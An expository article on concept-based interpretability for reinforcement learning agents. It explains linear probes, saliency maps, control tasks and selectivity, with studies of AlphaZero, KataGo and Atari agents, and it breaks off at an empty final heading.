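# Concept-based interpretability for diagnosing flaws in reinforcement learning agents

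## Game-playing agents, concepts and what a diagnosis must show

Concept-based interpretability is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network does in terms of ideas that people already have. In a chess program, researchers might look for traces of ideas such as a threatened king or an undefended pawn in the numbers the network computes when choosing a move. These methods can help diagnose why a program plays badly. Researchers cannot tell from a losing move alone whether the program failed to detect a danger, detected it but took a pawn anyway, or followed some other rule, and each of these problems needs a different repair.

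### How an agent learns and chooses

In this field, an agent is a program that has learned to play a game by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. At each step it receives a description of the game's state and picks an action, then receives a reward and the game moves to a new state. The reward may be points in a video game, while in chess it usually comes only at the end, for a win or a loss. Training favours behaviour that brings the largest total reward, called the return.

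Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. The value of a state is the return to expect from there if the agent goes on playing by its policy. A finer version, the action value Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the method behind many agents that play Atari video games, adjusts this last number after every step:

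Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets measures the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Chess and Go have far too many states for a table of such numbers, so a neural network estimates them. The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version in detail. The network's input is a grid of 8 × 8 × 119 numbers, which record where every piece stands and where it stood over the previous seven half-moves, together with castling rights and a few counters.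 Twenty layers follow. Each layer adds a computed correction to the numbers from the layer before and clips the result, producing 16,384 numbers. These numbers are the hidden activations, which concept-based interpretability analyses. After the last layer the network splits into two "heads". The policy head gives a probability for every possible next move, and the value head estimates how the game will end. The corrections in each layer depend on millions of parameters, or weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed, while the activations change with every position.

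AlphaZero chooses its moves by tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play, preferring moves that the policy favours or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate for every move that led there. In training it does this 800 times before each move. Because the policy guides the search, AlphaZero can examine far fewer positions than a conventional chess program such as Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

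AlphaZero also learns from its search. It starts with random weights and plays against itself, using the search to choose slightly better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the weights so that the policy moves closer to the moves the search favored and the value moves closer to the games' results. The improved network plays the next batch of games. McGrath and colleagues ran this cycle for a million training steps, switching to a newer network for the games every thousand steps.

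AlphaZero trains without any human games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) presents it as the first program to be both general and strong, since one architecture learned chess, shogi and Go. That generality makes the program harder to repair, because no programmer wrote a "king safety" routine that one could open and debug. If the network computes anything like king safety, it learned to do so in training, and the computation is unlabelled somewhere among thousands of activations.

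Many agents, including most of those that play Atari games, do no explicit search, so their errors can only come from the network. When an agent does search, a bad move may come from the network's own preference or from the search overriding a good one.

### Why a high score can hide a flaw

A score averages over the situations that arise in play, so an agent can score well and still play very badly in rare ones. Self-play makes this problem worse, because the opponent has the same weaknesses and does not exploit them. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) give the example of AlphaZero, which was exceptionally strong at Go but seemed unable to work out the consequences of a ladder, a chase across the board that human beginners learn early.

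*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more drastic case in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it steered games towards a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then lost. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had not revealed this flaw. More search did not remove it either, since the second program could still win when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

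The Atari evidence is broader and harder to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on fifteen games altered in ways meant to make them easier, or at least no harder, for people. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy highway, and in the altered version the cars stand still. Around 130 people practised on an original game and then tried its altered version, and average scores rose on thirteen of the fifteen games. The agents' scores mostly dropped sharply. Even the scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, fell by more than half on ten games.

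Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. That conclusion may be premature for some of the games. A row of parked cars looks unlike anything in training, so an agent might fail there because its network misrepresents unfamiliar images, even if it never relied on a bad rule. IMPALA also continued to outscore human experts on average across a wider set of altered games. A falling score is consistent with several explanations.

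### What counts as a concept

To look for a concept inside a network, researchers first have to say exactly what it is. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function, specified by a person, that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

c(position) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

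Other concepts, such as the difference in the number of pawns or a score for how freely each side's pieces can move, take many values. The team borrowed many of these functions from Stockfish's evaluation code and wrote 116 more for features such as forks, pins and pawn structures. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses functions that return one of a few classes instead of a number and can apply to part of a state, such as a single square. A workable definition of a concept is therefore a rule that people understand and that assigns a label or a number to a game state or to part of one.

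The definition deliberately leaves out the network, so the bishop-pair function gives the same value for a position whichever agent is playing, and can be used as a standard for checking the agent. The drawback is that loose ideas have to be turned into formulas. "King safety", for example, becomes whatever Stockfish's programmers wrote down, and if an agent's activations don't match the formula in some positions, the error may be in the formula.

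Some concepts, however, have no correct labels independent of the agent's behavior. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. The number of empty targets is a fact about the board, but their two main concepts depend on what the agent does later. "Box push direction" labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it: up, down, left, right, or never. "Agent approach direction" does the same for the agent's next step onto the square. Two agents facing the same board can therefore have different labels, and nobody can assign the labels until the episode is over.

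An error means something different when a concept depends on what this particular agent will do. If an agent's activations indicate a bishop pair where there is none, the agent has misread the board. If its activations indicate that it will push a box left, and it does so and ruins the puzzle, the activations accurately forecast a bad plan. The cause of the trouble must then lie elsewhere, perhaps in a fact about the walls that should have ruled the plan out. A concept can concern the future without depending on the particular agent. "White can force mate in three" refers to best play by both sides, so its truth depends only on the position.

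### Saliency maps and summaries of play

Saliency maps are a common way to explain a game-playing agent's behaviour. They highlight the parts of the screen or board that influence the agent. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make them for chess. The method gives the agent the position with one piece removed, records how much the outputs change, and repeats this for every piece. It then colours each square by the size of the change.

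The recipe depends heavily on which change one measures. In one of their positions White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen, far away on d1, plays no part. But removing a queen alters the evaluation of everything, so two earlier versions of the method mark her as important. Puri and colleagues replace the raw change with a score that combines two quantities:

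S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here Δp is how far the chosen move falls relative to the other moves when the piece is removed, and K is close to one when the other moves keep their relative standing. A piece scores highly only if both Δp and K are high. Forty chess players tried fifteen puzzles. They solved 57% of them without a map and 72% with the new maps, but only 41% and 25% with the two older kinds, which highlighted the wrong pieces.

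Even a good saliency map only shows which parts of the input influence an agent. A bright patch over the white king is compatible with an agent that registers the king as endangered, one that registers it as safe, and one that uses the king's square only to work out which side it is playing. People tend to supply the missing explanation themselves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of agents, and found further experimental evidence for three of them.

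Atrey and colleagues also tested some of their own interpretations of saliency maps. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a trained agent's map lit up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the wall, the bright patch did not follow the tunnel. In the maze game Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score throughout. Tampering with the display made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the kind of tampering, but the maps stayed nearly the same. The agent therefore did depend on the display, but the maps didn't show how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and warn against using them to confirm any.

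Saliency maps of agents trained on Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect. Yet Blüml and colleagues recount that the agent locates the ball by the opponent's paddle, which is programmed to follow the ball up and down. If that paddle is frozen while the ball approaches, the agent plays worse. The maps don't reveal this flaw, because the opponent's paddle is also something the agent should attend to when playing properly.

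A different tradition leaves the network alone and summarises what the agent does. Its best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks out short clips of play around important states. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the measure of importance, the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Such clips help a viewer form an impression of an agent, but they have two weaknesses as diagnoses. First, *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, so their summaries look similar. Second, the formula uses the agent's own Q-values. If the agent doesn't recognize a danger, it may assign similar Q-values to all its actions in that state. The state then counts as unimportant, and the summary leaves out the clip someone would need to fix the agent.

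Concept-based methods try to identify what a network's hidden activations represent. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) review ways to explain already trained agents, and distinguish highlighting inputs from "latent manipulation", which means reading and editing a network's internal representations. They prefer explaining trained agents to redesigning them, but concede that there are no true explanations to check the results against, and that the methods often produce measures with little predictive power. Researchers can read a plausible but unsupported story into concepts as easily as into highlighted inputs. A diagnosis can guard against this by making a chain of claims, each of which an experiment could refute.

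### The argument behind a diagnosis

A flaw, as opposed to a single bad move, is a systematic cause of bad play. To trace one to a concept, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The agent encodes the concept, meaning that its value can be read from the hidden activations.
2. The agent's play depends on that encoding.
3. In the positions where the agent fails, the concept is missing, misread, overruled, or displaced by a wrong concept.
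4. Correcting that, and nothing else, corrects the play.

Encoding is the easiest to show, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. The probe must be simple because the input already contains every fact about the position. A complex classifier could compute the concept from those facts, so its success would not show that the agent had done so. But McGrath and colleagues state that even their simple probes measure correlation, not causation. A network may compute something that no later layer uses.

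Testing whether an agent depends on a concept therefore requires an intervention, in which experimenters change the agent's activations and observe what it does. *Prism* (2026) reports such a test on Go agents that must assign each position to one of a set of learned concepts before moving. Replacing the assigned concept with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This is good evidence of dependence, but saying that an agent uses a concept is justified only by a stronger result, that the agent switches to the move the new concept predicts.

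How often a concept applies is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Prism*, the most common concept applied in 33.0% of positions, and playing random moves in those positions lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Another concept applied in only 15.4% of positions, but playing random moves there lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. These results measure how much the moves in those positions matter, not what the concept contributes to them. They still show that counting occurrences would lead someone repairing the agent to focus on the wrong positions.

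To link a misread concept to an agent's failures, a diagnosis must show that the misreading is more common in positions where play fails than in similar positions where play succeeds. If an agent misreads king safety in a tenth of the positions it loses from and also in a tenth of the positions it wins from, these rates don't link the misreading to the losses. Lovering and colleagues tested Hex agents both for encoding concepts and for winning with them, but they acknowledge that they did not show that failing to recognise a concept on a given board leads to failing to use it there.

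The strictest requirement is that a repair correct one thing "and nothing else". Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" intervention, from causal inference, for a manipulation that is aimed at one factor but also changes others. Retraining is close to an extreme case, since it may change every weight in the network. KataGo's developer added positions from the ring-shaped attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker of the same type still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo making 65,536 search visits per move. The retraining had made the attack harder without removing the weakness, so better results after a repair do not establish that the repair corrected the cause.

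The argument changes for two of the four kinds of flaw. If the concept is missing, the agent has no encoding to depend on, so the investigator must instead show that supplying the concept improves play. If a wrong concept controls the agent's play, the investigator must show that the agent encodes and depends on that wrong concept.

### One mistake, four possible causes

An invented chess position illustrates the differences. White, the agent, has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook on d1. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h6, a rook on e8, and an undefended pawn on d5. The agent takes the pawn with its rook. Black's rook then moves to e1 and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns block the king's escape and the white rook no longer guards the first row. Moving the h-pawn one square first would have given the king an exit. Even a short search would find the mate,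 so suppose the agent chooses moves directly from its policy, without search, and makes the same mistake in hundreds of similar positions.

The relevant concept is a "weak back rank", whose value depends only on the position. The value is "weak" if an enemy rook or queen could checkmate on the first row once the guarding rook left, and "safe" otherwise.

The concept may be **missing** because the agent met few back-rank mates in training. In that case, its activations do not separate weak back ranks from safe ones, and it evaluates the free pawn without accounting for the risk of mate.

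The agent may instead **misread** the concept. It encodes weak back ranks accurately when the enemy rook is close, but when the rook is at the far end of an open file, as here, its activations encode the back rank as safe. Taking the pawn is reasonable given that encoding.

If the concept is **overruled**, the activations correctly indicate "weak", and this lowers the probability of the capture, but the undefended pawn raises it by more.

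Alternatively, the agent may rely on the **wrong concept**. In its training games, back-rank mates nearly always came from a queen, and the agent learned to guard its first row when the enemy has a queen on the board. This rule worked in training because enemy queens and back-rank threats usually appeared together. Here the queens are gone, so the agent moves its rook off the first row.

From the outside all four agents make the same move. They come apart under a probe and an intervention:

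| Flaw | Reading in the failing positions | Effect of setting the encoding to "weak" | What cures the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No usable reading in any layer | No encoding to set | Training that creates the encoding |
| Misread | "Safe" | The agent gives its king an exit | The corrected value |
| Overruled | "Weak" | Little, since the value is already right | Less influence for the free pawn |
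| Wrong concept | "Weak", "safe" or none | None | Play that no longer hangs on the enemy queen |

If a simple probe fails to find a concept, the agent may still store it in a form too complex for the probe to detect. Moving White's h-pawn from h2 to h3 makes the capture safe, so one check is to compare the probability that the policy gives the capture on each board. An agent without the concept should give it a similar probability on both. If the capture is clearly less probable with the pawn on h2, the information is somewhere in the network, even if the probe didn't find it.

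An agent can appear to have misread a position when the probe is actually at fault, because probes can be unreliable in unusual positions. Setting the encoding to "weak" helps to tell the two cases apart, provided that the change is no larger than the natural difference between weak and safe positions. A much larger change might outweigh the attraction of the pawn and alter the move even in an agent whose encoded value was already correct. A concept that the agent had read correctly but overruled would then be mistaken for one it had misread.

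An overruled concept and a wrong concept are the easiest flaws to confuse, because in both cases the probe may read "weak" while the rook leaves anyway. Changing the position is again a better test than the probe. Removing the pawn from d5 makes the agent with the overruled concept guard its back rank again, while the agent with the wrong concept still leaves whenever it has any small reason to. Adding a harmless black queen, trapped behind its own pawns, makes the agent with the wrong concept keep its rook at home. That agent will also waste moves in other games guarding a safe back rank whenever a queen is on the board, so it would be worth searching for such needless caution before examining the network's internals.

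Real failures may have more than one cause. If setting the encoding to its correct value prevents 60 of 100 such blunders, misreading accounts for those 60, and the other 40 need a separate diagnosis.

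## Reading known concepts with linear probes

Researchers need to read concepts from an agent's hidden activations to tell whether it missed a danger or detected it and took the pawn anyway. They usually use a linear probe, which they train while keeping the agent's weights fixed.

### How to train a probe

Suppose the concept is "the side to move is in check". Researchers first collect a large set of positions and label each one 1 or 0, which a short program can do by applying the rules of chess. They run the agent's network on every position and record the activations in one layer. Then they fit a classifier that predicts the labels from those activations, and test it on positions not used in the fitting, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can memorise the positions it was fitted on. They repeat this for every layer and, if they have saved copies of the network from different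 stages of training (checkpoints), for each of those too.

For a yes-or-no concept the classifier is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight per activation, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the probability that the concept is present.

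Take a layer with only three activations, and a position in which they are (2, −1, 0.5). If the fitted weights are (1, 0.5, −1) and the bias is −0.2, the score is

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.2 = 0.8

and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The probe gives a 69% probability of check, and since this is above one half, the prediction counts as "yes". Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights and the bias until such probabilities come as close as possible to the labels.

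The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more confidently the probe predicts the concept. Researchers can therefore compare two probes by measuring the angle between their directions.

For a concept that takes many values, such as a mobility score, researchers leave out σ and fit an ordinary linear regression. They grade it by r², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

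### What AlphaZero's activations contain

The most thorough use of this method on a game-playing agent is still the chess study by McGrath and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random games between people from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. For concepts with many values, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 positions for the rarer ones. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from a change in AlphaZero.

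Each layer of AlphaZero has enough activations for even a linear probe to find patterns of its own. McGrath and colleagues therefore made their probes sparse. The fitting minimised

average of (prediction − label)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

with the same small penalty on the bias. The second term makes every non-zero weight costly, so the fitted probe relies on a small fraction of the activations. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is.

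The results for each concept were displayed as a grid called a "what-when-where plot", with layers along one side and training steps along the other. For many concepts, probe accuracy began to climb around step 32,000 of a million. Before step 16,000, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position. By step 64,000, probes on the tenth and later layers could predict it with an r² above 0.75, and accuracy levelled off around step 128,000. A second training run produced very similar plots.

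The timing roughly fits what the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik saw in the games. Before seeing these results, he looked through samples of 100 games between successive checkpoints. He thought the version from step 16,000 judged material crudely and the version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. He saw king safety as the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a handful of Stockfish's concepts. Material began to contribute to the prediction around step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from step 32,000. A probe that tracked something unrelated to play would be unlikely to match a grandmaster's impressions so well, but none of this shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts.

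Accuracy also varies with depth. Over the first layers, probes get steadily better at detecting whether the king is in check or whether a queen can be captured. This is partly because the architecture combines information only from neighbouring squares at each step, so a bishop on one side of the board can affect the activations for a queen on the other only after several layers. Accuracy for "the opponent threatens mate in one" keeps rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without help from the tree search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) revisits these plots and reports that the bishop pair is clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers.

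Linear probes predict some concepts most accurately from early layers and less accurately from later ones. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, this happened with Stockfish's total score for threats, the difference in piece counts, and "imbalance", a score for particular combinations of pieces. The later layers may have used the information and dropped it, or they may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the agent lacked the concept.

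A few concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network, and many of these involve pawns. The sparsity penalty may be the cause. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen by a positive activation on the queen's square. To read this fully, a probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares. Under a strict penalty, it may keep only the weights for squares where queens are most often in danger and miss capturable queens elsewhere, even though the network represents them. Pawns are more numerous than any other type of piece, so the penalty may affect concepts about them more.

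The probe's errors were also informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation, read from AlphaZero's tenth layer, was furthest from the actual value. In twelve of these the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all twelve Black's queen could be captured, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula does not need to account for such captures because its search plays out the exchange before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them. These errors therefore came from a difference between the human definition of the concept and what the network computes. This was the first concept, layer and checkpoint the team examined in this way.

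### Small boards and Go commentary

Few research groups can afford to train an agent at AlphaZero's scale. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained small agents by self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. No archive of human games exists for such boards, so they generated positions by letting checkpoints of their agents play each other, with some randomness in their moves. They collected 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples for each of four concepts.

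In the 4 × 5 agent, linear probes could detect a material advantage first, then a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 of the 100 rounds of training, and the availability of checkmate after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that this order reflects how an almost random player wins, since having more pieces makes an accidental checkmate more likely.

The 4 × 5 agent learned to draw nearly all its games, which is the correct outcome on that board, yet probes never found more than a weak trace of "in check" in its activations. An agent can evidently play well without encoding a seemingly basic concept in a form that a sparse linear probe can detect, so low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the agent is flawed. In the 6 × 6 agent, probes could detect material advantage and mating threats before training began. Its layers pass a copy of their input forward, so even with random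 weights the network retains a good deal of information about the board. High probe accuracy in a trained agent therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on the untrained network.

All these concepts came from rules that a program could apply, but nobody has written satisfactory rules for many ideas in Go, such as "sente" (roughly, the initiative) and good and bad "shape". Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, instead used people's comments on individual moves in about 10,000 games from a volunteer teaching site. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards contained 458,182 comments. They trained probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment on that position contained a given Go term.

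They probed two networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning. They measured each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random position whose comment contains a given word higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing would give 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, reached 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, reached 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo, possibly because only ELF OpenGo receives part of the game's history as input. "Atari", a threat to capture, reached 0.69 and 0.73, and "up" only 0.56 and 0.58.

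The low figures are probably due more to the comments than to the networks. "Up" has many everyday meanings, and a commentator seldom points out an atari that both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to label walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board itself, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.98. These rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers and the words from the comments in the later ones, which agrees with the idea that later layers hold more abstract information. But comments also depend on what a teacher finds worth mentioning, so a probe trained on them may respond to whatever makes a position instructive.

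### Concepts that fade in the deeper layers

The drop that McGrath and colleagues saw for a few of AlphaZero's concepts is the main finding of a later chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested six strategic ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), using positions from a suite of 1,500 that experts had chosen and labelled by theme. In layers 2 to 5, logistic probes were right 70 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 their accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

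The network in this study was trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The network learned to reproduce these estimates, about 15 billion in total, without playing against itself or receiving a reward. Without search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

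Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations which win games diverge from human thinking, and they call the deeper layers "alien". A simpler explanation is also consistent with the evidence. The network receives a position and a candidate move and outputs only an estimate of how good that move is, so it may stop storing a feature such as a knight outpost once it has taken it into account. The early-layer figures are also hard to interpret, because Lomasov and colleagues do not report how well their probes do on the bare description of the board. If a probe can already recognise an outpost from that description with 80% accuracy, the same accuracy in layer 2 would not show that the network had computed anything.

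The percentages depend on the probes as well as on the chess network. Two of the three kinds of probe used only the activations at the position in the input sequence from which the network produces its answer. The third, a small neural network, used the activations from the entire sequence but did worse on every concept, reaching only 57 to 67% on standard chess. Extra information cannot make a concept harder to find in principle, so this probe was probably too hard to fit with so few examples.

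Lomasov and colleagues also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes fitted on standard chess did worse on these positions. With the best kind of probe, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They report a drop of 10 to 20%, although the falls in their results table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes themselves may have failed to transfer. If knight outposts in standard games tend to come with a certain pawn structure, a probe can learn the pawn structure instead, and its accuracy will then fall in Chess960 even if the network still recognises outposts well.

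### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Accuracy can be misleading when classes are unbalanced. If only 5% of positions contain a mating threat, a probe that always predicts "no threat" is 95% accurate but never detects a threat. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by balancing their examples and rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Balancing the data can also mislead investigators when they use the probe on real games, where threats are rarer. Suppose a probe detects 90% of mating threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe positions, which gives it 90% accuracy on balanced data. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary positions contain a threat, the probe finds 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 safe positions. About two thirds of its alarms are false, and an investigator who trusted them would wrongly conclude that the agent detects threats where none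 exist.

**Correlated cues.** Players tend to have both bishops early in the game, when the board is full, so a probe for the bishop pair could score well by estimating how many pieces are left. Testing on new positions does not expose this, because the same correlation holds there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a probe alone whether it has found the concept or something correlated with it. The Go study contains a clear example, because Tomlin and colleagues also trained probes, as a check, to predict 60 ordinary words with no special meaning in Go. Most were much harder to predict than the Go terms, but "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko". Presumably the word tends to appear in certain kinds of position, and the probes had learned to recognise those.

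In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be when it relies on cues that accompany a concept. They trained ordinary linear probes on an image-recognition network, ResNet50, for 148 concepts such as "horse", using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then deliberately built misaligned probes. For each concept, they collected images that the first probe had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had classed as horses. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without the concept, so the second horse probe was trained without any pictures of horses. On real images of the concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the misaligned ones 74%.

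The two sets of probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the surroundings. Their probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and their probe for buildings often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps as a test for sky.

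The experiment may overstate the problem somewhat. The first probe selected the images for the second, so the two were bound to resemble each other to some degree. Some false alarms may also share real features with the concept, as a donkey does with a horse. And 50 examples of each kind is very few for a layer with so many activations, whereas the AlphaZero probes had tens of thousands of examples. However, a larger sample does not remove a correlation that holds throughout the data, and chess has many such correlations.

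The best protection against a probe that relies on a correlated cue is to test it on inputs where the cue and the concept don't occur together. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which examines probes of language models, finds that probes rely on an irrelevant cue whenever the training data link it to the target. It recommends naming the plausible cues in advance and, where possible, making edits that change only the cue. Such edits are easy in chess. If a probe for White's bishop pair might rely on the number of pieces, removing a rook from each side changes that number but keeps the bishop pair, so the probe's output should stay the same. The output should change when a knight replaces one of White's bishops, which removes the pair without changing the number of pieces. A probe that passes both tests may still rely on a cue that nobody thought of.

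The simplest way to check whether a probe has computed a concept itself, rather than read it from the network, is to train the same probe on the network's input and compare the scores. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this for the small neural network that recent versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions. They compared the input with the activations after the first hidden layer, using the concepts in Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation. For "winnable", a correction for endings that are hard to win, the probe's score was more than four times higher after the hidden layer than on the input. For "space", a measure of safe squares in the centre, the score hardly rose. A separate analysis of the network's evaluations ranked "winnable" second in importance among these concepts and "space" near the bottom, so in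 this case the gain over the input did reflect how important the concepts were.

An untrained copy of the network can serve as a second baseline. Tomlin and colleagues found Go terms significantly easier to predict from their trained imitator than from a random network of the same design. Hammersborg and Strümke found that some concepts were readable in their 6 × 6 agent from the start of training. If they had probed only the finished agent, they might have credited its training with those concepts.

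### Control tasks and selectivity

Baselines show what the network adds. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training the probe on a control task, unrelated to the concept, to measure what the probe can do by itself. The paper studies language, where a real task might be to predict each word's part of speech. The control task instead assigns each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

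A control task for chess could assign a label to each arrangement of pawns by coin toss and give that label to every position with the arrangement. Since an arrangement often lasts for several moves, many would occur in both the training and the test positions, so a probe with enough capacity to memorize the labels could reach a test accuracy above 50%.

The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives in its original form:

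selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe for "in check" is right in 90% of unseen positions and scores 55% on the control task, giving a selectivity of 35 percentage points. A large neural network trained on the same activations might score 96% and 84%, a selectivity of only 12 points. The neural probe is more accurate, but its accuracy reveals less about the agent because the probe is so good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this in language tasks, where linear probes were more selective than neural ones at similar accuracy.

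Many studies use a simpler control in which each example gets its own random label. Hammersborg and Strümke did this and got scores of about zero in every layer, as expected. McGrath and colleagues also included a random target among their controls. This kind of control can reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as test positions that were also in the training set, but not an overly powerful probe, because no classifier can predict independent random labels for examples it hasn't seen. That is why Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same random label.

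Selectivity also depends on how many answers are possible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports controls for small networks trained on artificial sequence tasks. On one task with two answers, the probes were right at least 99.97% of the time and the controls about 50%, so selectivity was about 50 points, the most that two equally common answers allow. On another task, the weakest probe was right only 93.8% of the time, but its selectivity was about 76 points because the controls were right only about 18% of the time. It would therefore be misleading to compare the selectivity of a yes-or-no concept with that of a five-way concept, such as the direction of a box push.

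Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object that a control task built this way looks nothing like natural language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same category, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. A probe that is bad at memorising might still be good at working out a real concept from the surrounding facts. The pawn task has the same weakness, because it requires remembering arrangements of pawns, while knowing whether a king is in check requires following lines across the board.

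Control tasks don't rule out correlated cues either. A horse probe that responds to grass could have excellent selectivity, because it has memorised nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the target property. A claim that an agent encodes a concept needs both a control for memorising and a test that separates the concept from correlated cues.

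### Testing probes against playing strength

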